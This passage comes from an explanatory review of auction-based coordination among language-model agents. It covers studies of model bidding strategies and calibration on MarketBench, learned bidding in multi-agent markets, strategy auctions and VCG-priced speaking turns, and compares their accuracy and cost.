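*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined almost 22,000 bidding plans written by language models from four families. In second-price auctions, the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which suits a first-price auction rather than a second-price one.

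Even a bidder with the right strategy needs to know what winning is worth. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict whether they could fix each of 93 software problems and how many tokens they would need. GPT-5.2 predicted a 63 per cent chance of success on average but succeeded 81 per cent of the time. It predicted that it would use about 2,900 tokens but used about 25,000. Gemini 3 Pro also succeeded 81 per cent of the time but had predicted 93 per cent.

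Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated an auction in which a model asks for a payment for solving the problem and loses $2 if it fails. If *p* is its chance of success, the lowest price at which it breaks even is

$$\frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1-p)}{p}.$$

Ignoring token costs, GPT-5.2's asking price should have been about $0.48 based on its true success rate, but the formula gives $1.16 for the rate it predicted. Buyers never paid more than $1, so it won only 5 per cent of the auctions and earned $0.006 per problem. If it had predicted perfectly which problems it could solve, it would have earned $0.385 per problem. When the models were given a summary of their past results before predicting, their predictions improved, but their average profit stayed about the same.

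### Training the bids separately

Gemp and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small program to bid for each agent, while the language model does the task. They observe that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors", because they don't adjust what they do to increase their own profit. Baum's agents don't do this either.

In the News Market, the system answers questions about invented business scandals. Eight publisher agents search four separate collections of documents, two agents per collection, and a sales agent writes the answer. The agents bid for control in first-price auctions, and each learns both the value of a state and how far below that value to bid.

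| Method | Correct answers (%) | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, small Gemini model | 48.4 | 0.035 |
| ReAct, large Gemini model | 78.8 | 1.060 |
| Market, small model, bids trained with PPO | 40.0 | 0.053 |
| Market, small model, bids trained with mirror descent | 73.4 | 0.102 |

The market with the best bidding method performs nearly as well as the large model at a tenth of the cost. Both markets used the same language model, so the difference in their results comes from the bidding method. In mirror descent, as Gemp and colleagues apply it, an agent bids a smaller share of the estimated value after each win and a larger share after each loss.

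PPO failed because it compared each profit with a running average. Suppose an agent had been earning 0.30 per purchase when competition was weak, and its rivals then raised their bids. The agent now needs to bid more to win. But if it bids more and wins with a profit of 0.10, that is below its average, so PPO makes the higher bid less likely. If it bids more and still loses, its profit of zero is even further below the average, so PPO again teaches it to bid less.

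But a central language model also guides these agents. Before each auction, it scores every agent from 0 to 10 for usefulness, and the bidding programs receive little other information. Its prompt includes an instruction to give the sales agent 0 or 1 until the system has found the facts it needs. Much of the order of work therefore comes from this prompt. Gemp and colleagues don't test the simplest alternative, letting the highest-scoring agent act.

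The central model is also expensive. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, the market answered 85.0 per cent of questions correctly and the small ReAct agent 84.8 per cent, but the market cost about eight times as much, almost entirely because of the scoring.

A third experiment used auctions to decide when to stop working on a mathematics problem. Agents that check or improve a solution bid against one that submits it, and work continues only while one of them outbids the submitting agent. With bids trained by PPO, the system solved 74.8 per cent of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions. A language model told to decide when to stop solved 72.6 per cent with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice gave 71.8 per cent. Here the auction did improve on central control with similar agents, but by only about two percentage points.

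### Auctions without resale

Other recent systems hold auctions among language-model agents but don't let the winner sell control to the next agent. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) auctions whole tasks. Models of four sizes each submit a short plan, and a central rule scores the plans on expected quality and cost. Before the final choice, cheaper models can improve their plans using examples from past auctions. On search tasks, the method was 3.5 points more accurate than always using the largest model and cost 42 per cent less. On coding tasks, it was 2.7 points more accurate and cost 25 per cent less. Because one agent does the whole task, it has no later sale price from which to judge whether an early step was useful.

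*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) auctions the right to speak in a discussion among agents that each hold part of the information. A learned estimate of a message's value, divided by its length, determines the bid. The program picks the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits into a token budget, and several agents can speak in one round. Each speaker owes a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment for the messages it displaces, but this payment goes to no other agent and only reduces the speaker's training reward, much like the bidding penalties of Shabadi and Mallik.

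Without the charge, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 84.3 to 77.5 per cent, and average token use across two benchmarks almost doubled. However, Fan and colleagues compared the charge only with no charge, so a simple fee per token might have worked just as well. Every agent also shares in the team's reward, and an early message gets credit through that reward instead of through the price the next speaker pays.
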